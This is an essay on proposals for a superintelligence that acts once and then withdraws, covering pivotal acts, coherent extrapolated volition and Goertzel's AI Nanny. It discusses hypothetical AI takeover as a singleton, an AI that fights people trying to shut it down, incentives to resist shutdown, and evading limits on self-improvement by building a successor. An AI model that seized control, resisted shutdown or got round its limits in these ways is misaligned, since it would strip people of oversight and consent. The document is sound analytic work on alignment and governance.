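# Superintelligence that acts once and then withdraws or deletes itself

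## What it means for a superintelligence to act once and withdraw

A superintelligence that acts once and withdraws is a hypothetical AI system that uses its power to make one limited change to the world and then gives up that power. In the simplest version, a research group is the first to build an AI system far more capable than any person or organisation. Within a few days, the system breaks into the computers of every other project close to building a dangerous AI, corrupts the software and ruins the specialised chips, without hurting anybody. It then deletes every copy of itself. Afterwards, the world has the same governments and disputes as before, no AI is in charge, and nobody is close to building a dangerous AI, at least for some time.

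No such system exists, but writers have explored the idea in proposals, thought experiments and fiction. The main proposals are coherent extrapolated volition (a system guided by what humanity would want on fuller reflection), the AI Nanny, the pivotal act and the night-watchman superintelligence. There are also stories in which a machine removes itself, and designs for systems whose goal is to shut down.

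### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at almost every kind of thinking, including strategy, persuasion, engineering and the design of further AI systems. It is aligned if it pursues what its makers or humanity intend, and unaligned if it pursues something else. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) distinguishes an aligned AI, which has only goals that fit appropriately with human ones, from a friendly AI, which is well disposed to people in general but may have some goals that do not fit. Much of the appeal of withdrawal comes from this difference. A friendly system with slightly mismatched goals might do people a great service in a week with little effect from the mismatch, but over ten thousand years of rule the mismatch could come to matter more than anything else.

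Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine could be one. The system that sabotages the laboratories is a singleton for a few days, or could be one if it chose. A commenter on Seth Herd's post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) thought it fairly likely that an AI strong enough to block every rival project would also be strong enough to impose lasting dominance. If so, nothing outside the system would prevent it from acting again.

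Lock-in happens when later generations cannot undo an early arrangement. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions, including Lukas Finnveden's, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A singleton is an obvious route to lock-in because, as Bostrom notes, good enough surveillance and security technology might make one perpetually stable. But lock-in can last without the ruler staying. A system that wrecked an industry, redrew a border or built a rule into every computer chip, and then vanished, could leave people without the means to reverse what it did.

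The last term is the acute risk period. *Acute Risk Period*, a short wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the whole stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy civilisation, whether by nuclear war or by an AI that quickly outgrows everyone else. In this sense, the period ends only when humanity has spread so far that no single act could destroy everyone. A narrower sense suits the proposals better, in which the period is the time when someone could build a catastrophic AI and nothing reliably prevents it. A system that stops dangerous AI and then withdraws would at best end this narrower period, because nuclear weapons would still exist.

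### Four forms of exit

Withdrawal can take four forms, which differ in what the system leaves behind.

| Form | Example | What remains | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The system sabotages the dangerous projects and erases every copy of itself. | The effects of the act, and nothing able to adjust them. | No, short of building a new superintelligence. |
| Dormancy | It does the same work and switches off, and its makers keep the files in a vault. | A complete superintelligence, and somebody with the key. | Yes: whoever holds the key can restart it. |
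| Replacement | It designs a better system, starts it and shuts down. | A successor, perhaps with more power than the original had. | Only if the successor agrees, or its design gives people a way to stop it. |
| Handover | It polices AI laboratories for ten years and passes a share of the work to an international agency each year. | Human institutions with new powers, and perhaps the system in a lesser role. | Yes, for as long as the system keeps the means to take its powers back. |

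Deletion looks like the cleanest way to withdraw, but it creates a dilemma. If the act stops everyone from building another superintelligence, nobody can build one to repair the first one's mistakes, but if it doesn't, the danger can return. The creators also still know how they built the system, so unless it disables them too, they are left with that knowledge and no competitors.

A superintelligence that goes dormant instead of deleting itself remains available to make repairs, but it also becomes something worth fighting over. In the discussion under *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?*, an essay on whether people can determine a superior mind's goals, a commenter imagines a group keeping such a system in a box, ready for further acts of destruction at the group's direction. The commenter thinks a full-scale military confrontation over access to the box is almost inevitable.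 That is a strong forecast to base on a few lines, but any state that knows of the box has a reason to seize or destroy the system before another state does.

Replacing a superintelligence counts as withdrawal only if its successor is weaker or easier for people to overrule. Herd sketches a hopeful ending in which the government that controls the first superintelligence sabotages foreign projects, uses the system to work out how to give an AI good values, and then launches it or a successor as a fully autonomous ruler. Copies of that ruler permanently watch all of humanity to prevent anyone from building an uncertified AI. The first system may well be gone by then, but the singleton still holds power.

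Handover is the only form that lets people practise before the system is gone. It needs someone competent to receive the powers, and the most likely recipient is a body of the kind described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In one of that paper's scenarios, the world coordinates to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, perhaps leading to a global moratorium until researchers are justifiably confident that they can proceed safely. But if governments can set up such a body unaided, they have little need for a superintelligence to do it first. If they cannot, it is unclear why they would run it well once the superintelligence had gone, unless the years of supervision had taught them how.

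### Why people want it to leave

One reason to withdraw is that the future should stay open for people to decide. *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?* sets an AI that truly cares about a flourishing civilisation as the long-term target, but warns in a footnote against trying for this first. It recommends some minimal act that ends the acute risk period and buys time for reflection, so that humanity can work out how to do the job properly. It calls building an all-governing mind in a hurry, before anyone understands the task, "dumb". On this view, withdrawing is part of the purpose of the act, because a system that stayed on as ruler would settle the questions the pause was meant to leave to people. A commenter on Herd's post adds that people don't agree on which values are correct, and that nobody who lived through the industrial revolution would have guessed that it would lead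 to climate change. A ruling system would also have side effects of that size, and if its position were irreversible, nobody could correct for them.

Another concern is that the system's aims will change, or that they were slightly wrong from the start. Another participant in the discussion of the essay argues that even a well-aligned superintelligence may drift away from human values as it learns, because learning can shift the meaning of the concepts that define its values. A short stay gives drift less time, but it protects much less against a flaw present from the start, because the system is at full power while it acts. Bostrom's point about bad singletons explains why people worry so much about small flaws. When an ordinary state goes wrong, its neighbours overtake it or intervene, some of its people emigrate, and better-run countries give the rest an example to copy. None of these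 corrections operates inside a bad singleton, so the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

Dependence worries people even when the system's aims are perfect. *Varieties of Doom* describes a machine that paints, composes, commands and governs better than any human and can serve everyone at once. Even if the machine is benevolent and generous, the paper argues, "we are still left with the problem of wallowing in our own inferiority". If the system leaves, people no longer have to compare themselves with it, but they also lose its medicine, science and good government. People who are ill or poor might not accept that loss.

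The remaining reason is that a superintelligence would lack legitimacy, because nobody elected it. The argument is sharpest in the work of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom means having no master, even a lenient one. Luck retells Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases. The horse is not free, because the rider could stop it at any time. By the same reasoning, a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity merely by being able to interfere at will, even if it never did.

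Luck sets out this argument in order to resist it. He points out that a perfectly good God with the power to intervene would dominate people in exactly the same way, so anyone who accepts the argument ought to hope that God does not exist. Believers, and others who would like there to be such a God, must therefore reject one of the premises. But the objection gives little reason to do so to someone who is content to hope that there is no God.

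If Pettit is right, a promise of restraint does not help. Bostrom describes a machine singleton that would be virtually undetectable in daily life, a subtle enforcer of a few background conditions, and on Pettit's account the people living under it would still have a master. Only the loss of the capacity to interfere ends the domination. That favours deletion, or a handover that strips the system of its means. Dormancy merely passes the reins to whoever holds the key. (From outside, of course, an undetectable enforcer and an absent one look much the same, and so it is doubtful whether anyone could believe in the departure.)

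Withdrawing afterwards also does not make the act legitimate. One commenter on Herd's post observes that breaking into other countries' computers and destroying property is plainly illegal, and imagines a case in which most of the public does not believe in the danger. People try to shut down the machine that is sabotaging their laboratories, and the machine, convinced that they will go extinct if it loses, fights them and wins. Leaving afterwards would shorten the offence, and perhaps that is worth a good deal, but the public would still not have consented to any of it.

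### Staying or leaving

The four reasons all favour withdrawal. A short comment under *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?* raises a difficulty with it. After carrying out the great act, a system either shuts itself down or stays to oversee what follows. If it stays, it will do more than the one act. If it shuts down, it cannot correct any problem that emerges later, and so "we are asking for a very high level of perfection and foresight".

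The first branch is close to true by definition. The second depends on how much upkeep the act needs. Deflecting an asteroid needs none, but keeping dangerous AI from appearing needs a great deal, because people will look for ways around whatever the system did. The same commenter gives the example of a system that destroys the graphics chips on which developers train most AI. Developers could still train AI on ordinary processors, only more slowly. To prevent that too, the system would have to leave the world with almost no computers, which the commenter estimates would probably kill billions of people. A superintelligence would presumably foresee this problem, but it is much less certain that it could foresee every workaround that people's ingenuity and politics might produce over decades.

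The system can make the choice between leaving and staying less stark in three ways. First, it can attempt a more limited act. *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* lists preventing all hostile superintelligences, ideally "only temporarily", as a candidate act. A temporary block needs less foresight, but the result then depends on what people do with the time. Second, the system can leave a monitor behind. But a monitor that recognises a dangerous project, judges it and stops it is itself an AI with the power to overrule people, so the system has partly stayed. Third, it can stay for a fixed term. Each added year gives it a chance to notice its errors, but also means another year in which people depend on it and its aims might drift. The proposals differ largely in how long the system stays, from a few days to 200 years.

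Versions of this idea differ in what the system does, what makes it leave, who holds power afterwards, and what happens if it missed something. The version in which the system sabotages the laboratories and erases itself is reasonably clear only about the first, and even there someone has to decide which projects count as dangerous and how close they must get before the system acts.

The story gives no reason for the superintelligence to leave, and such a system would usually be expected to stay. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it once it is off, so it has some reason to prevent people from switching it off, and the same is true of nearly any definite goal. Ordering the system to leave may not be enough either. *How could you possibly choose what an AI wants?* argues that what a sufficiently powerful system finally does depends on what it would prefer after reflection, whatever its makers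 told it. The essay also holds that a mind could in principle reflect and still want to spend eternity building giant granite spheres, which suggests that a mind could also reflect and still want to leave. But according to the essay, getting an AI to care that deeply about any chosen thing is most of the problem. One commenter doubts that a goal of sabotage would be as stable as a goal of helping a civilisation flourish. An AI that helps will probably enjoy the result and go on wanting it, whereas sabotage offers nothing to enjoy, so it is less clear why a mind would still choose it on reflection.

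After the system withdraws, power returns to whoever held it before, with one large exception: if its makers still have their notes, they could build another. If the system overlooked a laboratory or wrongly judged it to be years behind, that laboratory could develop its own superintelligence without hurrying, because its rivals would be in ruins and the one system that could have stopped it would have deleted itself.

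## Coherent extrapolated volition, a system meant to replace itself or shut down

A superintelligence that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would withdraw if people would want it to, had they thought the matter through, whereas the machine that sabotages the laboratories has no particular reason to leave afterwards. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed CEV as the goal of the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote only about what such a system should aim for and treated how to build one as a separate and harder problem.

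### What people would want

The idea begins with a problem about helping someone. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without really helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he chose A. To find Fred's volition, the friend imagines what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This is extrapolation, and here the step is so short that most people would just say Fred wants box B.

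Now suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who is asked how a superintelligence should be programmed. He would need years of teaching before he could answer, and by then he might be unrecognisable to his present self. Yet even today's Fred would not want a machine that covers the solar system in paperclips, so some of his wishes already apply. A coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) system would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive in this way and act where the results agree.

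The definition is one long sentence, which Yudkowsky calls poetic and then explains clause by clause. Humanity's CEV is what people would wish if they:

- "knew more", as Fred would if he knew about box B;
- "thought faster", like a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and after another week's thought sees a much simpler way;
- "were more the people we wished we were". Fred plans to kill Steve and says Steve is dangerous, but he really just hates him. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is no part of his volition;
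- "had grown up farther together", since a person who worked everything out alone in a padded cell would end up somewhere else.

Under the remaining clauses, the system acts only where the extrapolation converges, and it leaves options open if the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made. It also acts only where people's wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. People's wishes also govern the extrapolation itself, including which of their desires should count. Finally, they govern how to interpret the result. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that the procedure can rewrite or entirely replace itself, so the definition allows the system to withdraw.

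Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to judge how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable or random the answer is, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as he is now, ranging from answers he would readily accept to answers he would not understand at all.

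### The first procedure and the place to live

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic". A dynamic is a procedure that estimates people's volition from knowledge about their minds. An initial dynamic is only the first such procedure, and it is meant to work out what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, a legislative procedure, a god, or no AI at all.

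Yudkowsky chose this indirect goal because he expected the programmers to make mistakes. If they wrote their favourite moral principles into a superintelligence, everyone would have to live with the errors permanently. A procedure that searches for its own replacement can drop errors, so the first version only needs to be good enough to find a better one. For the same reason, he starts from humanity as a whole instead of granting each individual their own wish. The collective procedure could decide to switch to the individual one, but the individual one could never switch back, so any flaw in its rules about how people affect each other would last forever.

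He keeps this role strictly separate from a second one that CEV might take on, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". This would be a standing arrangement, with the system somewhere behind it, that set a few universal background rules, something like laws of nature, and left individual lives alone. One of the present rules is that people grow old, weaken and die, and he would like to see it changed. The rules should be few enough for anyone to learn and open enough for people to understand and predict their world. The arrangement would last only as long as humanity needed a breathing space to grow up, and he guesses that people would want only "emergency first aid" from it.

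He left all this out of the initial dynamic because the rules were guesses, and because removing such a rule from a running system is harder than adding one later. He had mixed up the two roles when he wrote the paper, noticed within two days, and left the mistake in the text with a correction beside it.

The correction also affects how the system could be shut down. The draft had a rule that humanity's extrapolated volition should need much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen, so a fairly widespread wish for the system to stop might have been enough. Yudkowsky then moved this rule to the Nice Place to Live, because a system that needs broad agreement before it changes anything could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt. In its place he proposes only that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite everything, and he doesn't say how strong.

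### The exits

The system would ordinarily withdraw by replacing itself. It works out which program people would want in its place, writes it and overwrites itself. The new program need not be weaker than the old one. Yudkowsky guesses that it will contain a bill of rights, which might permanently bind every later system, including systems that people vote for after changing their minds. The original machine would then be gone, but an extrapolated vote from its first moments would still govern the far future, a kind of lock-in that the programmers are forbidden to cause themselves.

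The second exit is an orderly shutdown. If people's extrapolated volitions are against being carried out, the system replaces itself with something else they want or "vanishes in a puff of smoke". Yudkowsky stresses that this needs no added clause, because a system that does what people would want will also stop if they would want it to. One of his examples is a system that learns to predict human moral judgements and then predicts that people wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict their judgements.

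A controlled shutdown covers the case in which spread and muddle are too high for a clear answer. The young system must not guess but leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky would first let it extrapolate further until people's wishes fit together and, if that failed, try once more in a different order of evaluation. After that it should fail, on the ground that humanity apparently doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. Some chaos may be unavoidable, because a simulation detailed enough to predict a person well might itself be a person. If the system has to use cruder models, the spread could become too wide even for emergency first aid.

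The last exit is gradual and resembles a handover. People's current decisions always count for something in their volition, but the system overrides a decision that their future selves would look back on with horror. As people become wiser and better informed, their decisions and their volitions converge, until a direct vote gives the same result as the extrapolation. Yudkowsky calls this an "intrinsic switchover" to direct voting. Nobody has to choose a date for it, and nobody outside the system can tell when it has happened, since only the system can compare the votes with the volitions. The system would not explain its decisions, because Yudkowsky thinks that arguing with people, or even showing them its reasoning, would hurt them, since they ought to work out their own philosophy.

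The design allows the system to leave but does not require it to. In a December 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky gave his own picture of a good superintelligence. It would set up a world that works by better rules, fade into the background and finally end by "folding up and vanishing when it is no longer needed". But he added that he was barred from programming this in, because it was only the opinion of one human mind. In the discussion below the post, Phil Goetz asked whether a system able to abandon CEV would be almost certain to do so at some point. Another participant answered that a choice made for reasons does not become more likely just because time passes, giving the example that he was free to cut off his own hand with an axe but had reasons not to. By the same argument, a CEV system with good reasons to stay could stay indefinitely.

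A commenter in the same discussion, evidently Nick Hay, since the reply addresses him by name, set out the sequence of events more precisely. On his account, the system changes nothing significant in the outside world before it overwrites itself, though it can't avoid tiny effects such as the vibrations any computer makes. It runs for a while and then replaces itself with a program that, by default or if anything goes wrong, shuts down silently and wipes the AI clean. Hay admitted that the 2004 paper contains almost nothing on implementation and that he was describing a system true to its spirit, so the silent wipe is a reader's elaboration of the proposal. It is a sensible one, but avoiding significant outside effects before the overwrite is harder than it sounds. As the reply to Hay pointed out, the system may need to gather more information about people without damaging anything, and only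 a machine with a fair grasp of what people value could follow the instruction "look but don't touch".

On this timetable, a CEV system acts once by writing its successor, and everything that happens to the world afterwards is the successor's doing. If the system wipes itself before then, it has done nothing, and every other project is still working on its own AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky expected one of them to destroy everybody through carelessness, so a safe failure would leave the acute risk period unchanged. The programmers would be free to try again. He would allow them about three attempts, and thought anyone who needed more was incompetent. The next attempt might start from an idealised human with a push towards altruism.

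### If the extrapolation is wrong

Most of the ways the system could come to replace itself or shut down depend on its estimate of what people would want, so a bad enough mistake in that estimate would also prevent it from leaving. Suppose its model of human minds gives too little weight to how much people dislike supervision. It would conclude that better-informed people would be content with it, and it would stay. It would see those who protested as arguing against their own wiser judgement. Yudkowsky promises that "If we scream, the rules change", but the system still has to work out how much weight to give the screaming.

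The controlled shutdown helps only in part because it responds to uncertainty. It would stop a system that could not make sense of people, but not one that had confidently misunderstood them. Hay's silent wipe has the same limit, since a program can wipe itself only after noticing a fault.

Yudkowsky would not trust a human this much. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred objects. Yudkowsky thinks people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them. He says machines call for different precautions. That is fair if the machine extrapolates far better than a politician does, but whether it would is in doubt.

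He replies that the checking has to come first. His general rule is not to trust anything, whether a procedure or a moral principle, "until you see that it works better than you do". The programmers should not irrevocably start the system until they have verified that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such a system works sensibly. They might also appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the extrapolated outcome and can only approve or reject it. The programmers have no right to adjust the result to their taste, but they can always decline to go ahead.

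Yudkowsky also raises the main objection to the Last Judge, which is that letting someone from the present forbid the outcome gives the past a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there. A better future is bound to contain something that horrifies people today. A judge horrified by the outcome would therefore have to decide whether the extrapolation had gone wrong or morality had progressed, which is hard for someone to tell from within their own century. Yudkowsky was not sure a Last Judge would be necessary, and said the problem deserved its own essay.

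The Last Judge's single-bit veto is also the only safeguard against a different disaster, in which the extrapolation is accurate and the people are bad. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might cohere on a vote to strip the other 20% of any say. None of the system's exits would trigger, because the majority would be satisfied and there would be no chaos to detect. He refuses to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the initial dynamic, since that would amount to taking over the world on behalf of his own opinions. He also says that if he wrote ten such rights, he would get at least three wrong.

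The judge's protection is temporary. Yudkowsky writes that at some point the programmers must make the last decision and give up any special role. Until then, people can stop the system whatever it has calculated. Afterwards, it can be stopped only on the basis of its own estimate, or by direct votes once that estimate allows them. The two safeguards therefore never operate together, and if an error appeared only when the successor was running, the only check on it would be the estimate that contained the error.

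Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on a site about AI alignment, develops the check in more detail. It describes a trade-off between safety and temptation. In its example, ancient Greeks who built a CEV machine and looked at its output would be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, and might override it. If they resisted the temptation to look, an unnoticed bug might turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is that the person who looks should sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to steer a second attempt. Looking may itself be dangerous, since the simulated future could contain things that damage the viewer's mind.

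The page also proposes a check that needs no living human judge. The system extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the project's contributors separately, and these extrapolated contributors can only accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the system tries again without those parts of people that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If they reject this too, the AI shuts down safely. This gives the system another way to shut down, and it handles the bad 80% well. It helps less with error, because if the same method produced both the proposal and the voters, a mistake in it could easily corrupt both, whereas a living judge at least has a separate brain.

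### Whether anyone should build it

Some critics would object to a CEV system even if it reliably replaced itself or shut down as intended. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, argues that it is unethical to create any intelligent agent that decides humanity's fate for it, even if the builders could make the agent perfectly predictable and friendly. He argues that people care about determining the conditions of their own lives, and that giving one agent all control is undemocratic however it uses that control. He would prefer a machine that may improve itself only in step with human minds, so that nobody ever becomes superintelligent relative to anybody else.

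Yudkowsky would answer that CEV hands nothing to an outside ruler, because the system only carries out humanity's own wishes and stops if humanity wishes it to. I doubt that this would satisfy Cortese, and it probably shouldn't, because he objects to having decisions made for him and the system would still decide for him whether he would mind. His second complaint, that it is wrong to confine a self-modifying mind to a fixed set of values, is weaker, because the 2004 proposal is for a procedure that may rewrite its own aims, so long as people would want it to.

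*What I Think, If Not Why* was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in the discussion that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such a system as an act of war, however well its makers meant. Another participant suggested that CEV already deals with this, because the AI would destroy itself if enough people felt strongly enough. But rival governments would have to act while the system was still being built, before anyone had run the calculation. They could rely on a shutdown that depends on their extrapolated wishes only if they already trusted the people writing the code.

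In the same thread, Wei Dai objected to the calculation itself. He saw no way for the programmers to predict a good outcome if they let the machine extrapolate moral knowledge taken straight from human brains without understanding that knowledge themselves. He wanted people to understand human morality and moral growth well enough to forecast them before anyone built them into a machine. The reply he got was that morality can't be compressed, and that the machine has to look in human brains because the details exist nowhere else. That explains why the builders can't write the answer down in advance, but it doesn't resolve Wei Dai's objection. The objection also applies to the system's exit, because builders who can't predict what the extrapolation will value can't predict when it will decide to stop.

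Yudkowsky later became much more cautious about who should try this. Arbital presents CEV as something to do with a very advanced AI if its makers are "extremely confident" that they can align it on complicated targets. It considers CEV unsuitable for a first attempt, because even a phrase such as "know more" involves value judgments. The machine would first have to learn what people mean by their instructions, and CEV would build on that understanding. The first AI should instead carry out a limited task, and the project's members could agree beforehand to make CEV the goal of their second.

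The later account treats the shutdown differently. In the 2004 version, humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and the system would then shut down. On Arbital, disagreement over something like pizza toppings means only that the AI should leave pizza toppings alone, and a finding that people agree on nothing at all, even on not being killed by a paperclip machine, is a sign that the builders chose a silly way to extrapolate. A shutdown for incoherence would then be a reason to fix the design. This seems right to me, but it weakens the exit, because builders who expect a coherent answer will be inclined to keep trying until they get one. The page warns that if an attempt finally passes after a dozen failures, it is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

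In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky conceded a hidden flaw of this kind, which Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. It concerns Bostrom's idea of settling moral disagreements by bargaining, as in a parliament, which the page had used to explain how a minority with strong feelings could protect what it cares about. In the original version, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1, a failed bargain is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm.

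The system would find no spread or muddle here as a warning sign, because the bargain has a definite result. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject a random dictator as the starting point. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a mistake, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV, and that unenhanced humans probably should not attempt it, even with a long time to think.

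## The AI Nanny, a caretaker with a term of 200 years

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher then working on the open-source system OpenCog, proposed the AI Nanny in 2011 to give humanity a long time to think. He believed that nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would stay friendly while it improved itself, and that Yudkowsky's ideas, including CEV, would need astonishing advances in mathematics. So he suggested first building a lesser machine that would protect people from their own technology for 200 years and then give up its power.

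### The machine and its orders

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argues from five premises. First, nobody can in practice halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, smaller groups with less money and skill can do more damage; his example is a few hundred gifted, disaffected young scientists who join terrorists. Third, people will become less and less able to watch for such dangers themselves. Fourth, a caretaker is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity, the point at which AI far beyond human ability transforms the world. Fifth, a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. This premise is a value judgement, and it is his reason for making the caretaker leave.

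The caretaker is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can deal with almost any kind of problem, whereas a narrow AI does one kind of job. Goertzel wants it to be only mildly superhuman, though he explains this as being as far above people as people are above apes, which is a long way. It draws on surveillance systems all over the world, commands a huge force of robots, and has connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It works out which actions will best achieve its goals, and its makers write these in at the start:

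- a strong inhibition against changing those goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence;
- a mandate, in Goertzel's words, to "cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years";
- an order to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers;
- a mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
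- a strong inhibition against doing anything whose result a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew of it beforehand;
- a mandate to stay open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel offers this as a sketch of a class of systems and does not rank the seven by priority. Several of the objections depend on what happens when two of the seven conflict.

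Goertzel admits that installing such a machine would take something like a world government. Either one party would seize power and switch the Nanny on, or the strongest states would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. He finds both conceivable. But Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argue that states are very unlikely to agree even to ban AGI, because its benefits are too attractive and cheating is too hard to detect. An agreement to put one machine in charge of everyone would surely be harder to reach, so a seizure of power looks likelier.

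Critics also worried that the builders might add a secret override so that the Nanny obeyed only them. Goertzel replies that rivals who suspected an override would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, which gives the builders a reason not to add one. This is an odd safeguard, since suspicion alone would be enough to get the builders tortured, even if they had added no override. He also suggests an open, international and democratic project, which is more reassuring but needs the cooperation that he and Pitt doubted.

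### Who takes over

When the Nanny's term ends, a more intelligent AI replaces it, so people do not get back the power that the Nanny took from them. A CEV system might conclude that people want no AI at all, but a Nanny that follows its mandate could not conclude this. People influence the successor during the term by doing the research that shapes it. Asked what happens after the 200 years, Goertzel says he has no idea, "and that's the whole point", because by then people would understand far better what is possible. The successor would decide whether anyone could remain an ordinary human, but Goertzel hopes that those who prefer to may do so. He also hopes for many copies of himself, some remaining much as he is and others merging with vastly powerful AIs.

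The mandate is unclear about whether the Nanny could step down early. "Within 200 years" sets a latest date, so it could step down as soon as a good successor existed. But Goertzel treats the term as fixed when he considers the case in which researchers learn how to build a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years. He accepts that everyone would then wait another 180, and says that nobody would be dying in the meantime and people would be having a pretty good time.

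A fixed term has an advantage over CEV as an exit rule, because the system does not need to judge when to go and everybody can see whether it has left on time. If 200 years is only the latest date, the Nanny has to judge when a successor is good enough, and a misjudgement could keep it in place until the deadline.

A fixed date takes no account of whether anyone is ready, and Goertzel calls 200 a "somewhat arbitrary number". If the hard problems are still unsolved when the term ends, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. But the mandate he wrote doesn't allow for this. In the 200th year, the Nanny must hand the world to a more intelligent AI whether or not anybody knows how to make one safe, and if there is none, somebody must build one in a hurry. A second term would require a different rule,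 such as an order to switch off on the date and let people decide whether to restart it. That rule seems better, and under it the Nanny would go dormant instead of being replaced.

*Nanny AI*, a LessWrong wiki page by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, describes a Nanny that could delay the Singularity until a set date, until certain conditions hold, or permanently. A condition would avoid the arbitrary date, but somebody has to decide when the world has met it. (The night-watchman superintelligence, a later proposal, replaces the date with people's agreement.) The permanent version comes from Goertzel's own *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that takes up a suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers thought that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely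 reason is a "motivational defeater", meaning that people or human-level AIs will abandon the effort. Goertzel argues that they might do so by building a Nanny, either to delay the Singularity until they understand it better or to prevent it for ever.

A permanent Nanny contradicts Goertzel's own premise that very long bans are undesirable, and it is a ruler, since it never leaves. Its design, though, is almost the same as the temporary version's. Without the mandate to cede control, the other six mandates describe a system that governs indefinitely and resists any change to its goals. People who agreed to the temporary version would be relying on that one mandate to end its rule.

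### Preparing a successor under a ban

*LINK* (Althaus, 2011) opened a discussion of the proposal on LessWrong. A participant called jimrandomh found some merit in it but could not reconcile the Nanny's handover to a better AI with its order to suppress threatening technology. "The better AI would itself be a threatening technology", he wrote, and preparing it would take research and prototypes. Carl Shulman, who has written on arms control for AI, replied that Goertzel probably meant to stop only unauthorised or unsupervised work.

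Shulman's reading removes the contradiction by making the Nanny a licensing authority, which forbids AI research except for projects that it approves and monitors. Goertzel says the Nanny would notice a dangerous project because it would be much more intelligent than the people running it, like a person watching a room full of chimpanzees. But the mandate requires the successor to be more intelligent than the Nanny, which is not allowed to improve itself rapidly to keep up. Supervision would therefore be hardest at the end, when the successor is nearly ready and the Nanny is the less intelligent of the two.

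Researchers could avoid this by working only on theory and switching on the first real successor, untested, on the last day. They could also build prototypes below the Nanny's level and hope that going above that level brings no surprises. Goertzel and Pitt give reasons to doubt the purely theoretical route. They do not expect anyone to be able to guarantee that an advanced AI will be friendly, and they recommend developing AGI and the ethics of AGI together, and sooner rather than later. If researchers learn how to make AI safe largely by working with real systems, a caretaker that forbids such systems prevents the learning that its 200-year term is meant to allow.

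A caretaker that allows some AI research has to decide where to draw the line. Goertzel and Pitt report that a workshop of about a dozen experts tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusions. They think no rule for telling narrow AI from early AGI is clear enough to become government policy. The Nanny might be better than the experts at telling them apart, but researchers would have to trust its judgment.

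The Nanny could also build its successor itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, warn that a system with a built-in reluctance to improve itself quickly might get around it by making a copy without the reluctance. In most designs this is a failure, and the same failure arises in systems whose goal is to be switched off. For the Nanny, though, building such a successor is very close to what it must do to cede control. Its makers would need a system that refuses to create anything smarter than itself until the end of its 200-year term, then willingly hands control to a smarter system.

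Because the Nanny acts to achieve its goals, it would also have reason to favour a successor that will keep pursuing them. If it has any influence over the choice, the next ruler may inherit its list of goals, including any mistakes in it.

### Whether a caretaker is easier to build

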